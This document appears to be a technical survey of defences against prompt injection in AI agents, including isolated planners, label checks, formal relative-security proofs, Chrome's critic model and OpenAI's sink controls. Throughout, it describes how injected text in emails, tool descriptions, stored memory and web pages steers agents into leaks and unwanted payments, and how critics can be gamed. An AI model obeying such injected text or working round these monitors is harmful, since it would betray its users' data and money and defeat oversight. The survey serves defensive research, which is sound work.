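Isolated planning made almost no difference to the success rate of the attacks tested in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026). The attacks succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA in 65 of 74 configurations (87.8%), compared with 67 of 74 (90.5%) for an ordinary agent that chose each action after looking at the screen.

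That result doesn't apply to CaMeL with its policies on, and most of the attacks targeted values and branches, which isolating the planner isn't meant to protect. More surprisingly, 89% of the attacks meant to introduce an action outside the plan also succeeded, perhaps because a planned click can have an unplanned effect. On a different benchmark, OS-Harm, CaMeL-NOVA stopped all 51 attacks that Zingrillo and colleagues tried.

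Before the agent opens any page, their own system, COBRA, limits which sites each branch may contact, which operations it may perform and which values it may send. Software then checks the outgoing web requests and tool calls instead of the clicks that caused them. None of the 199 attacks in the full benchmark succeeded, and COBRA kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's clean utility.

COBRA doesn't verify that a branch's condition is true, so an attacker may still choose the branch, but COBRA limits what the attacker can do with it. A language model also writes these limits and can get them wrong. Zingrillo and colleagues compared them with hand-written limits in 30 cases and found 28 correct, one too strict and one too loose.

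### Keeping the planner's input clean

CaMeL's protection depends on its planner reading only trusted text, which is easy to get wrong when agents give each other work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which one CaMeL agent calls another as a tool. The first agent's program can insert text from a database into its message to the second. The second agent treats the message as a request from its user, so its planner reads the injected text as an instruction.

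Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and tested five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent ran its own copy of CaMeL. The success rate fell to zero when the agents used separate channels for instructions and data, though the attacker could still influence which planned branches the agents took.

Attackers can also use tool definitions to influence the plan. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) showed that an app's description could cause the planner of an earlier system, IsolateGPT, to leave out a competing app. To prevent this, ACE hides the installed apps from the planner.

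ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute. A model sees only the request, invents the tools the task would need, and writes a program that uses them. For "summarise file.txt", it might invent a document loader and a text summariser. Another model then matches each invented tool to an installed app. It judges every pair separately, so one app's description can't steer the system away from another app. Finally, ACE runs each app in isolation, with only the data it needs.

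Before running the program, ACE also checks where data could go. The user labels each request by how sensitive it is, and each app has a security clearance. ACE rejects a plan that could, for example, send bank details to an app without clearance for financial data. The check covers every branch, including those that may never run, to catch the kind of hidden flow that CaMeL's interpreter misses. Li and colleagues give no formal guarantee that it catches every such flow, because Python is too complicated to analyse completely. The labels mainly control where data may go, so they wouldn't reveal that the account number on a bill was false.

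None of InjecAgent's 1,054 attacks succeeded against ACE. As with PlanGuard, this is expected, because every attack in the benchmark needs tools outside the plan. The utility figures are more useful for judging how much hiding the apps hurts performance. With GPT-4o, ACE used the app the task called for in 83.6% of cases. Nearly all the failures came from matching, which succeeded in 84.3% of cases, while 99.1% of the matched plans ran without error. With two other models, the overall success rate was only about 60%. On a separate set of tool-use tasks from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 reached the right final result at least 80% of the time.

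A dishonest supplier can still get its app chosen by offering a useful function. In 2,000 trials on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, ACE used an attacker's app three times, each time because the app's description suited the task. Li and colleagues reasonably don't count these as successful injections. But hiding the apps from the planner doesn't help determine which suppliers can be trusted with the user's data.

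### Baya writes the program before it opens the website

ACE's planner works without a list of the installed apps, whereas Baya gives its planner a detailed, trusted description of everything a website can do. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built these descriptions by hand for four test websites. They started from the sites' programming interfaces and added functions for actions that worked only through the browser.

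A coding model turns the user's request into a Python program and tests it against simulated responses, without access to the live site. A separate process then runs the program. If the program fails, the model may revise it up to three times, using error messages that the trusted interface generates. These messages can indicate that a quantity is missing, but they must not include a review or a username. Baya can therefore recover from some errors that would break a fixed plan, as long as no error message contains text that an attacker wrote.

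Baya completed an average of 77.8% of 581 WebArena benchmark tasks across three models. An ordinary agent with the same interface and a browser completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. Planning beforehand therefore didn't reduce utility here, but Baya's lead over the better of the two ordinary agents was 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Baya took 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the agent that had the same interface, and cost about twice as much. The time and cost figures exclude the work of building the interfaces.

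The WebArena tasks suited this approach. Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which 81% of them needed only ordinary code once the program was written, and the other 19% also needed a model to interpret text. None was an action-open request, a type Baya can't support.

In the security test, Baya had an attack success rate of zero, against 16.2% and 25.5% for the ordinary agents. Those two percentages count runs in which the agent took a step towards the attacker's goal. The ordinary agents reached the goal itself in only one combination of model and website, where 5.6% of attacks succeeded completely. The test shows that Baya resists being diverted, but it could show little reduction in completed attacks because the ordinary agents completed so few.

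Chow and colleagues exclude what they call outcome manipulation, in which an attacker changes the result of the user's task without adding any action to it. For example, a seller might get the agent to buy a counterfeit. Baya makes some of these attacks harder, because only 11 of 627 programs passed website content to a language model when they ran. In the rest, the seller's text could not influence a model at that stage. But a program that picks the highest-rated headphones under $200 still relies on the ratings and prices it retrieves. If a seller has inflated the ratings, the program will put the wrong headphones in the cart even though it sorts the ratings correctly.

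## PlanTERS proves what a fixed plan does and does not guarantee

Debenedetti and colleagues argued, but did not prove, that CaMeL is secure by design. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives proofs for simplified models of agents that follow a plan. Its framework, PlanTERS (Plan-Then-Execute Relative Security), appeared in November.

In PlanTERS, trusted software runs a plan that a planner wrote from the user's request. A language model does the steps that need one, such as summarising an email. Unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, this model can also call tools in most of the examples, so an injection can add calls to the plan. A monitor, which is ordinary software, allows or refuses each call.

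Dongol assumes a worst-case language model, where the attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions and when it obeys them. A proof under this assumption holds however the attacker words an email. Defences that rely on the model's cooperation do badly under it. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it, fails because a worst-case model obeys marked text too.

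### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

The classical standard for secrecy is noninterference, which requires that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's private data. Suppose Alice's assistant answers emailed meeting requests with her free times. An attacker can send a meeting request like anyone else and learn when she is free, so the assistant violates noninterference even when it works as intended. The usual remedy is a policy that lists what a program may release, but an agent gets a new task each time, so somebody would have to write a new policy for each task.

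Counting every obeyed injection as a breach doesn't help either. If the attacker emails an instruction to send Alice's free times and the assistant obeys, the attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

Dongol instead compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model reads untrusted content only as data and never obeys it. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks.

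A leak, in this definition, takes two runs, r₁ and r₂, in which the user's secrets differ. The attacker supplies the same content in both (Act) but observes different things (Obs):

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

The attacker can then tell the two secrets apart. For each such pair, the reference agent must have two runs that reveal the difference between the same secrets. Both runs must contain the same attacker content, but it can differ from what the real agent read. A leak caused by an injected meeting request is therefore allowed if an ordinary meeting request could lead the reference agent to reveal the same difference.

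The idea comes from processor security. Processors guess which way a program will branch and run ahead, and Spectre attacks recover secrets from the traces that wrong guesses leave behind. *Relative Security* (Derrick, Dongol and colleagues, 2025) compares a program run this way with the same program run in order, to see whether running ahead adds any leaks.

### A summary, a meeting and a fence

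Dongol's simplest agent, Leaky Summariser, looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The plan sends nothing to anyone. But the agent can also fetch web pages, and an injection makes it fetch one from the attacker's server with the account number in the URL. The request changes with the account number. The reference agent never fetches anything, so it doesn't have this leak, and Leaky Summariser is therefore not relatively secure.

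Fenced Summariser is the same agent with a stricter monitor, which withdraws the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. Dongol calls such a withdrawal a fence. The model may still try to fetch the page, but the monitor blocks the attempt, so nothing reaches the attacker.

Meeting Reply is an agent like Alice's assistant. An injection makes it send her calendar to someone who hasn't asked for a meeting, but the agent still counts as secure because a genuine request would have got the same calendar. Dongol acknowledges that the agent has exceeded what Alice authorised. In Reset Code, the agent also holds a private reset code, and the injection makes it send that too. This agent does not count as secure, because no email could make the reference agent send the code.

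The fence has to come early. In the next three agents, the plan itself withdraws the sending tool, at different points:

| Agent | Order of steps | What an injected message can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Early Fence | Withdraw the tool, then read the email | Nothing, because no message goes out |
| Middle Fence | Read the email, withdraw the tool, read the secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
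| Late Fence | Read the email, read the secret, withdraw the tool | The secret |

The comparison with processors fails here. Derrick and colleagues want fences placed as late as possible, since a fence slows the program and only has to come before the instruction that leaks. But an injection adds its own leaking call, which the model may make at any time after reading the injection.

### The fence theorem

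The main result generalises Fenced Summariser to every plan. An agent is relatively secure if four conditions hold:

- At the first untrusted read, the monitor revokes every tool that an injection could call.
- Nothing later in the run restores those tools.
- Each injection is a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor blocks it and the reference agent waits. Every other step comes from the plan, and both agents take it under the same monitor in the same state. The attacker therefore receives the same messages from both.

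The schedule condition excludes any model whose compliance with an injected instruction depends on a secret or on the monitor's last refusal. Real models may well behave like that. A fence would block their injected calls too, so the result can probably be extended, but Dongol leaves this to future work.

The ban on restoring tools is awkward for an agent that handles one email after another. In Stale Loop, each new report from the user restores the sending tool while the previous email is still in the model's context, and the model then follows the instructions in that email. Starting a new session with an empty context before restoring the tool fixes this. The proof for endless loops also requires that the model can't keep following such instructions forever.

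Dongol checked the theory in Isabelle/HOL, which verifies each step of a proof by computer. The work covers 25 example agents in about 31,600 lines. Ten are secure and nine leak. For the other six, security depends on what the attacker can see, whether the model follows markings, or what happens to data that an injection changes. Most of the findings that an agent is secure cover only the attack in the example, so a theorem about every plan is useful.

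The fence can also block actions the user requested, though. Fenced Summariser loses no functionality because its plan never fetches a page. But for "Pay the bill in the email", the agent has to read the email before paying, and a fence on payments would block the payment.

User approval is one way round this, if the user approves the exact call. In Tool Approval, Alice approves her reply, but the monitor records only that the agent may send one message. An injected call uses that permission to send her private data, and the monitor then refuses her real reply. If the monitor also records the approved text, only that text can go out. Even then, an attacker who can observe when the message is sent may learn something about the private data. An injected attempt to send that data succeeds only if it equals the approved reply, and the reply then leaves one step early.

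### Leaks through calls the plan already makes

Some injections need no extra call. They corrupt a value, and the plan sends it.

Suppose the plan reads Alice's private notes and an email, has a quarantined model draft a reply from both, and sends the draft to whoever wrote the email. Without an injection, the draft would depend only on the email. But injected text in the email can make the model copy the notes into the draft, which the plan then sends to the attacker. Refusing unplanned calls doesn't prevent this leak, because the call that sends the draft is the one Alice wanted.

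Labels like CaMeL's stop this leak because the draft inherits the notes' private label and the monitor blocks it from being sent. But the monitor also blocks legitimate drafts. Dongol proved this agent secure for every possible behaviour of the quarantined model, but the result is less impressive because the agent never sends a reply. A better plan would keep the notes away from the quarantined model unless the reply needed them.

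Labels on values can also fail to track information revealed by which branch a plan takes. In Tagged Branch, the plan sends 1 if the quarantined model gives one answer and 0 if it gives another. Both numbers are public constants, so the monitor allows either. Injected text can make the answer depend on the notes, and the attacker then learns one bit of information about them from the number received. Foerster and colleagues studied branch steering as a way to control an agent's actions, whereas here it extracts information. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to prevent this, but Dongol did not model that mode.

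A stored variable can leak in much the same way. The agent in Poisoned Variable reads a secret and an email, then sends the email's text back to its author. Here the injection can be a small program instead of a single call. If the agent obeys it, the program overwrites the variable holding the email's text with the secret, and the agent then follows its plan and sends the secret to the email's author. A fence can't cover the sending tool, because the plan needs that tool. Running any such program on a copy of the agent's memory, then discarding the copy, prevents the overwrite. Dongol proved that a fence is then sufficient, provided it covers what the program reads as well as what it calls. If the fence didn't cover reads, a program could use a secret to choose which of two of the attacker's web pages to fetch, and the attacker would learn the secret from which page was requested.

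### The plan is the policy

Nobody has to write a release policy for PlanTERS, because the plan serves as the policy. The verdict is therefore only as good as the plan. If a planner mistakenly writes a plan that sends Alice's account number to everyone who emails her, the reference agent sends it too, and the real agent still counts as secure. Dongol puts the planner's correctness out of scope.

A monitor that refuses every call also satisfies relative security. The reference agent runs under the same monitor, so both agents are equally useless, and relative security doesn't measure usefulness that both have lost.

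Taking a tool away can make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan includes sending the attacker a secret, and an injection makes the agent fetch a web address that contains the same secret. The agent is secure relative to the reference agent, which reveals the secret anyway. If the monitor revokes only the sending tool, the reference agent stops revealing the secret, and the injected fetch becomes a new leak.

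The definition also ignores how much effort a leak would take without the injection. Suppose the plan lets anyone guess a four-digit code and replies "right" or "wrong". If an injection makes the agent send the whole code, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because an attacker could already tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them. In practice, the injection gives the attacker the code without the repeated guessing. Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, rules this out, and fenced agents satisfy it too.

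### Hijacks that reveal nothing

PlanTERS covers only data leaks. If an injection makes an agent pay the attacker a fixed sum, the agent can still be relatively secure, because the attacker learns nothing about the user's data from the payment.

Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, fills this gap with a property called relative integrity. Whatever an attacker can make the real agent do, some content must be able to make the reference agent do, given the same trusted inputs. Dongol's example is an agent with the task of paying the invoice in Bob's latest email:

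| What an injection in the invoice achieves | Could an invoice make the reference agent do it? | Relative integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays Mallory instead of Bob | Yes, by naming Mallory as the payee | Holds |
| The agent pays Bob, and Mallory as well | No, because the plan has one payment | Fails |
| The agent pays Bob and deletes his email | No, because the plan deletes nothing | Fails |

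A changed payee passes because an attacker who can write the invoice doesn't need an injection to change it. This is the same problem as the false bill, and a proof about the plan can't prevent it. An agent that always pays both Bob and Mallory also passes. Dongol classes this as a bug because the attacker has no influence over that behaviour.

The fence theorem extends to relative integrity, with the same drawback. In Dongol's model of an AgentDojo banking attack, a fence on payments stops the extra transfer but also blocks payment of the bill. Allowing payments only to the user's known billers is less drastic, but an injection could still cause one of them to be paid twice.

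Checking leaks and actions separately can miss an attack. Dongol models a support desk that emails a customer's order details if a quarantined model classifies the customer's email as containing the right credential. An injection makes the model accept anyone. Both checks pass, since the reference agent also confirms correct credentials and sends order details to customers who supply them. But the injected email works for every customer, while no single email would work for every customer with the reference agent. To catch this, Dongol requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions, a property called relative robustness.

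The weakness has also appeared in practice. In Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to guard an account with a password, a single input got past 43 of the 77 working defences that players tried it on. The support desk can fix the weakness by having the model extract the credential and ordinary software compare it with the correct one.

### What a real system must supply

The proofs are about models of agents, so they apply to an actual system only if it matches those models. For instance, every tool call must go through the monitor, and the attacker must not learn of refusals. An error message that shows which request the monitor refused may reveal a private setting.

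Dongol's framework excludes agents whose model chooses every call, as PlanGuard's does, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to run. It also excludes tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker operates. Poisoned tool descriptions are out of scope too, although an appendix models one such attack by treating the descriptions as untrusted text.

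A fresh session must also be free of untrusted data from earlier sessions. In an attack on ChatGPT called SpAIware, a web page got an instruction into the assistant's long-term memory, and the instruction came back in every later conversation even though the context was emptied between sessions. Dongol's model of the attack becomes secure once the monitor treats that memory as untrusted and fences the agent whenever the memory loads.

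Sources that the plan treats as trusted need the same scrutiny. An attacker can write even in a user's own calendar if it accepts invitations from outsiders.

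## SPA and Google Chrome decide what a clean context may contain

PlanGuard's planner receives the user's request and the tool definitions. A working assistant could also give its planner material such as the conversation so far and the results of earlier tasks, and a user who writes "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday" expects it to use them. But an attacker may have written part of that material days earlier. For each input, a designer has to ask who can write to it and what the planner or checker can't do without it.

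| Input | Who can write to it | What becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier, which may be a website | Planning calls by their exact names and arguments |
| Results stored from earlier requests | Anyone whose text the agent read at the time | Finding "the invoice we discussed yesterday" |
| Earlier conversation | The user, and the agent after it has read untrusted data | Understanding "book the second one" |
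| Summary of a proposed action | The agent, and any website whose labels or names it copies | Checking the action at all |

Tool descriptions are a particular worry in a browser because websites have begun to supply their own tools. The Web Model Context Protocol (WebMCP) lets a site offer functions, such as adding an item to a basket, to an agent in the visitor's browser. Google (2026) warns agent developers that a site may hide instructions in a tool's name, parameters or description.

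In separate guidance for websites, Google (2026) recommends labels that mark a tool as read-only, as having serious consequences, or as returning untrusted output. These labels are useful if the site is honest, but a dishonest site can mislabel its tools. An agent can therefore safely let a label make it more careful, but not less. Google advises agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or labels clearly indicate otherwise, and a dishonest site could exploit that exception by presenting a tool that makes changes as read-only.

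The conversation is hard to handle because the user's messages and the agent's replies deserve different levels of trust. The user's earlier messages are as trustworthy as the current one. The agent's replies may repeat text from a poisoned page, but a user who writes "the second one" usually means an item on a list in one of those replies. Anthropic's checker for tool calls receives only the user's messages and the calls themselves. Some assistants also store parts of a conversation for later. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in agents and found, among other weaknesses, the preconditions for an attack that poisons chat memory.

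### An invoice stored on Monday and paid on Tuesday

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents a planner for agents that carry information from one request to the next. In its example, the user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details. An attacker has put a false account number and an instruction in the invoice. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it.

If Tuesday's planner is shown what the agent stored so that it can find the right invoice, it also reads the attacker's instruction and may write it into the plan. Girrens and Wang call this a delayed planning attack. Withholding everything the agent reads on Tuesday from the planner doesn't prevent it, because the poisoned text arrived on Monday. In a delayed execution attack, the planner writes the right plan, but the payment uses the false account number from the stored invoice.

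*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) attacked planners whose input included untrusted text and found them easier to mislead when the goal was vague. With the model Qwen-Plus, attacks succeeded in 81% of runs on a financial report but 44% of runs on a trip with set destinations, dates and a budget.

SPA relies on the observation that a planner usually needs to know what a stored result is, but not what it contains. It splits each result into three parts: the value itself, a security label and a description. Later planners receive only the description, which consists of:

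- the format of the result, such as a record with a payee, an account and an amount
- a note on why the plan included the step
- a note on what the result represents
- a reference to the request that produced it.

The planner wrote both notes on Monday before any tool ran, so the invoice couldn't influence them. On Tuesday the planner finds an entry for the details of the Acme invoice and writes a step that retrieves it. Only the software that runs the plan handles the account number. The planner also receives a record of the user's earlier requests, but no tool outputs.

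SPA has two ways of handling tool descriptions. In one, concrete mode, the planner reads the descriptions of the installed tools, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that a malicious description could influence the plan. The planner also writes its notes after reading those descriptions, so a dishonest tool supplier could perhaps influence a note, which SPA would then give to every later planner as trusted text.

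Abstract mode prevents this by hiding the installed tools from the planner, as ACE does. The model that later matches the planner's invented tools to real ones reads the real descriptions, but can't change the plan's steps.

### Labels that stop the false invoice and the real one

Hiding stored values from the planner doesn't correct a false account number. SPA therefore gives every value two labels, one for confidentiality (how secret it is) and one for integrity (how far the system trusts its source). If the levels form a simple ranking, a value made from two others gets the label

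(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (max(c₁, c₂), min(i₁, i₂))

so it is as secret as the more secret source and as trustworthy as the less trustworthy one. A tool f may receive data with the label (c, i) only if

c ≤ C_in(f) and i ≥ I_in(f)

where C_in(f) is the most secret level the tool may receive, and I_in(f) is the least trustworthy level it may act on.

Suppose the payment tool requires trustworthy input. The account number came from an email, so it is labelled low-integrity and keeps that label in storage. When Tuesday's plan passes the number to the payment tool, the check fails and SPA rejects the plan. Having a quarantined model summarise the invoice first doesn't change this, because the summary inherits the invoice's label. Actions inside a branch also inherit the label of the branch's condition, so an untrusted email can't trigger a payment by making a condition true.

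SPA makes this check on both sides of every branch before it runs anything. It can do this because its planning language is limited to six kinds of step, with no arithmetic, and a variable created inside a branch doesn't exist outside it. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL through a variable that a skipped branch would have changed, so this leak can't occur in the same form in SPA. ACE also checks plans in advance, but less completely, because it writes them in Python.

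But a genuine invoice also arrives by email and gets the same low label. If the payment tool requires trustworthy input, SPA blocks payments to the real Acme as well as to the fraudster. CaMeL's policies can prompt the user about an unfamiliar account, but SPA has no way to raise a value's integrity after somebody has checked it. Girrens and Wang suggest adding one, and also setting different requirements for different arguments, so that a payment might take its reference text from an email but not its account number.

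### What SPA's experiments found

AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, so it can't test memory. Girrens and Wang rewrote its 97 tasks as conversations of two to five turns, in which later turns need results from earlier ones. In one, the user asks about a networking event in the calendar, then asks in a separate message for the email addresses of the people invited. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, served as both the planner and the quarantined model. Each set-up was run 949 times under attack.

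| Set-up | Clean utility, single requests | Attack success, single requests | Clean utility, conversations | Attack success, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions visible, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Tool descriptions visible, label checks | 29.0% | 0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Tool descriptions hidden, no label checks | 14.1% | 0% | 12.6% | 0% |
| Tool descriptions hidden, label checks | 6.7% | 0% | 9.7% | 0% |
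| Tool descriptions and stored values visible, no label checks | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.6% |

By itself, planning before reading stopped nearly all the attacks. The four that succeeded against single requests all came from one banking task, in which a sensitive tool received text that the quarantined model had read. Three caused transfers and one changed a password. SPA can't add steps to a plan, so the planner must have included the transfer and password calls.

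The label checks stopped all four attacks, but they also reduced clean utility from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of runs ended at the check, typically because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required more trusted input. The 0.2% in the conversations is two runs. SPA had rejected the plan in both, but AgentDojo still scored them as successful attacks, so the true figure is probably zero.

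Withholding stored values from the planner lowered clean utility much less, from 65.9% to 62.5%. When a suitable result was in storage, the planner retrieved it 95.4% of the time from the description alone. Including cases where an earlier turn had failed to store anything lowers that rate to 80.1%. The effect of showing the values varied widely by type of task. It raised utility on banking tasks from 56.2% to 81.3% but lowered it on travel tasks from 70% to 50%, though there were only 20 travel tasks.

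The benefit of withholding stored values is harder to judge. Attack success was 0.6% with the values visible and 0.3% without, a difference of about three runs in 949. Girrens and Wang call the attack they used a weak test of this danger, because it wasn't designed to stay in storage and mislead a later planner. The experiment shows that a planner can work without stored values, but it doesn't measure how often reading them would lead to a hijacking.

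SPA completed far fewer tasks when tool descriptions were hidden. About three quarters of those runs failed because SPA couldn't match an invented tool to a real one, and no travel task succeeded. Even the low scores in the table overstate its performance, since five banking tasks counted as complete although the agent had done nothing. ACE matched tools successfully far more often, but it used different models and tools, so it isn't clear how much of SPA's drop comes from the method itself.

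### Chrome's critic judges one action at a time

Google has put an isolated checker into Chrome. Parker (2025) describes it on behalf of Chrome's security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. A Gemini model reads web pages and chooses the agent's next action. Google calls this model the planner, although it isn't isolated from untrusted data. The checker is a separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, which approves or vetoes the proposed action based on whether it serves the user's goal.

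The critic judges each action only against the user's goal. It does not write a full plan, so nothing like PlanGuard's list exists before the agent starts reading. This suits web browsing, where a planner could hardly list every click in advance. But harm can also come from several steps that each look reasonable, or from a purchase made twice. The critic could catch these only if it also received the earlier actions, and Parker doesn't mention that it does.

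Google's critic receives "only metadata about the proposed action" and no "unfiltered" untrusted web content, so that a page can't poison it directly. Parker doesn't list what the metadata includes. If it describes the action only as a click on button 12, the critic can't distinguish adding a shirt to the basket from paying for it. Including the button's label would expose the critic to text written by the website.

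The same problem arises with WebMCP. Google recommends that a critic compare the user's prompt with the tool's name and arguments, but the website chooses the name, and the agent chooses the arguments after reading the site. Google suggests that sites keep names to 30 characters, which leaves little room for an instruction, but a dishonest site could still call its payment tool "check_balance".

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), the website's owner marks every element that contains other people's text, such as reviews and product descriptions. Software replaces each marked element with a numbered placeholder. The main agent can click a placeholder that is a link or a button, but it has to ask a quarantined model about the content. The agent still sees the layout and the site's own wording, which a critic limited to metadata may lack. The protection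 works against a malicious reviewer but not a malicious shop, because it relies on the owner to be honest and mark every such element.

### Which websites the agent may open

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's content. An agent logged in to several sites can get round this rule by carrying data between them. For each task, Chrome's design gives the agent one list of sites it may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. If a page contains a frame from a site on neither list, such as an advertisement, the model doesn't receive the frame's content.

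What Parker calls a gating function decides which sites belong on the lists. Like the critic, it receives no untrusted web content. Before the agent opens a new site, a variant of the critic judges whether the site is relevant to the task. It does the same when a page sends the browser to a new site on its own. Ordinary software also allows a web address written by the model only if it is a known public one, because a hijacked model could hide private data in the address.

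The gate can easily block an agent that tries to open the user's bank site when it should be buying groceries. Screening sites is harder when the request is to find the cheapest headphones, because almost any shop is relevant, including one run by a fraudster.

*Prismata* (2026) applies the same idea within a page. A policy model receives only the task and selects the sources of content the task needs. Cancelling a subscription, for instance, shouldn't require anything written by other users. Software then removes content from all other sources before the agent reads the page, and it checks the target of every action the agent returns. Predicting which sources matter may be easier for a model in a clean context than predicting which buttons the agent will have to press.

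Google launched with a simpler gate that tracked only the sites where the agent may act. Soon afterwards, in January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome with Gemini and found that it met the preconditions for an attack in which a malicious page uses the agent to steal content from another site. This result would be expected if the separate reading list wasn't yet in place. They carried out the whole attack only on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, so they didn't show that an attacker could get past Chrome's other defences.

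*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), Google's August update, still describes a critic that receives only metadata and an agent limited to relevant sites. It doesn't mention whether the reading list has been added. Neither of Google's posts reports how many attacks the critic stops or how often it vetoes something the user wanted. Google does test Chrome with automated attacks, and it offers up to $20,000 to researchers who breach these boundaries.

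### After a rejection

When Chrome's critic vetoes an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which tries again. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user. This process is sensible when the agent has made an ordinary mistake, but if an attacker has hijacked the planning model, the feedback helps it find an action that the critic will accept.

Girrens and Wang chose the opposite for SPA. A rejected plan ends the request, and SPA withholds the reason from the planner, because a planner with that information could revise an unsafe plan until it passed. This rule also reduces utility, since SPA ends requests over mistakes that a second attempt might have fixed.

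According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company's coding agent may look for a safer way to proceed after its checker blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand. Parker gives no such limit for Chrome.

As a further safeguard against the most damaging actions, Chrome's agent must ask the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before making a purchase or payment or sending a message. The check for sensitive sites uses a fixed list, so an attacker can't persuade the agent to skip it.

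### OpenAI's approach limits the damage

In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI assumes that some attacks will mislead the agent, and aims to limit what they can achieve. This approach doesn't depend on a clean plan or a clean critic. OpenAI argues that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks people use on each other, and that filtering them out is much like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests.

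OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker. Some customers will lie to get a refund, so the worker's employer caps the refunds that any worker can give. OpenAI looks for combinations of a source, which is a way to influence the agent (such as a stranger's email that it reads), and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (such as sending data to a third party).

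A mechanism called Safe Url guards that sink. It is designed to detect when the agent is about to send a third party information from the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url doesn't depend on what the user's request allows, so a vague request doesn't weaken it as it would a reference plan. But it protects only against leaks, not against a payment to the wrong account. OpenAI reports that its models refuse most of the attacks it knows of, but gives no success rate for Safe Url.

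OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works within fixed limits on files and network access. When it asks to go beyond them, a separate reviewing agent takes over the decision, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. OpenAI says the reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. It checks only these requests, whereas Chrome's critic vets every action, including harmless ones.

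OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy for the company's own use of Codex. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. A policy like this doesn't depend on a model's reading of the request, so a vague request can't loosen it. But it also can't adapt to a particular task, so a site that one job needs stays open to a hijacked agent during all the others. Chrome's gate can be narrower, but only if a language model that never sees the page can work out which sites the user's task requires.

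## SIEVE marks which parts of the plan must be filled in later

A planner that never reads an email can't know the account number in it, but it can specify where the number should come from. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) builds a defence on this idea. SIEVE, short for Selective Integrity Verification and Escalation, lets the agent work as usual and checks its tool calls against a plan, as PlanGuard does. But its plan marks the parts to be filled in later, and a call that departs from the plan goes to a second check instead of being refused at once.

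### Three sources for an argument

Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request, the tool definitions and a description of what each tool returns. From these it writes what the paper calls an Intent Graph. Each node in the graph is an expected tool call, and links between nodes record which calls must come first. For every argument of a call, the graph names one of three sources:

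- a literal, which is a fixed value taken from the request
- a field, which is a named part of an earlier tool's output
- an output, which is everything an earlier tool returned, for cases where the planner can't tell which part will hold the value.

For the request "Pay the bill in the email from Northside Water", the graph might look like this:

```
bill      get_latest_email(sender = Literal("Northside Water"))
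payment   make_payment(account = Output(bill), amount = Output(bill))
link      bill → payment
```

The email is free text, so the planner can only refer to it as a whole. If the bill came from a billing tool that returns a record with labelled entries, the planner could refer to just the account number by writing `account = Field(bill, account_number)`. If the user had stated the amount, the graph would contain `amount = Literal(84)`.

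When a tool returns a list, the plan can't specify which item to use, even if the output is neatly structured. Suppose the user wants to change a rent payment, and a tool returns all the scheduled payments. Rent could be first or fifth on the list, and its position is unknown when the plan is written. SIEVE therefore requires the planner to refer to the whole output instead of guessing a position.

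### What ordinary code can settle

When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code looks for a matching node. A node matches if it uses the same tool, it has not run yet, and the calls before it have run. If exactly one node matches, the code compares the arguments. The result is "pass", "deviation" or "unresolved". All but the last two rows of the table show how this works for the version of the bill that comes from a billing tool.

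| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the account and amount in the record | Pass | Both values match their fields |
| Pay a different account | Deviation | The value conflicts with the field |
| Pay the same bill again | Deviation | The payment node has already run |
| Send an email | Deviation | No node uses that tool |
| Pay an account found in a free-text email | Unresolved | The code can't tell which part of the text is the account |
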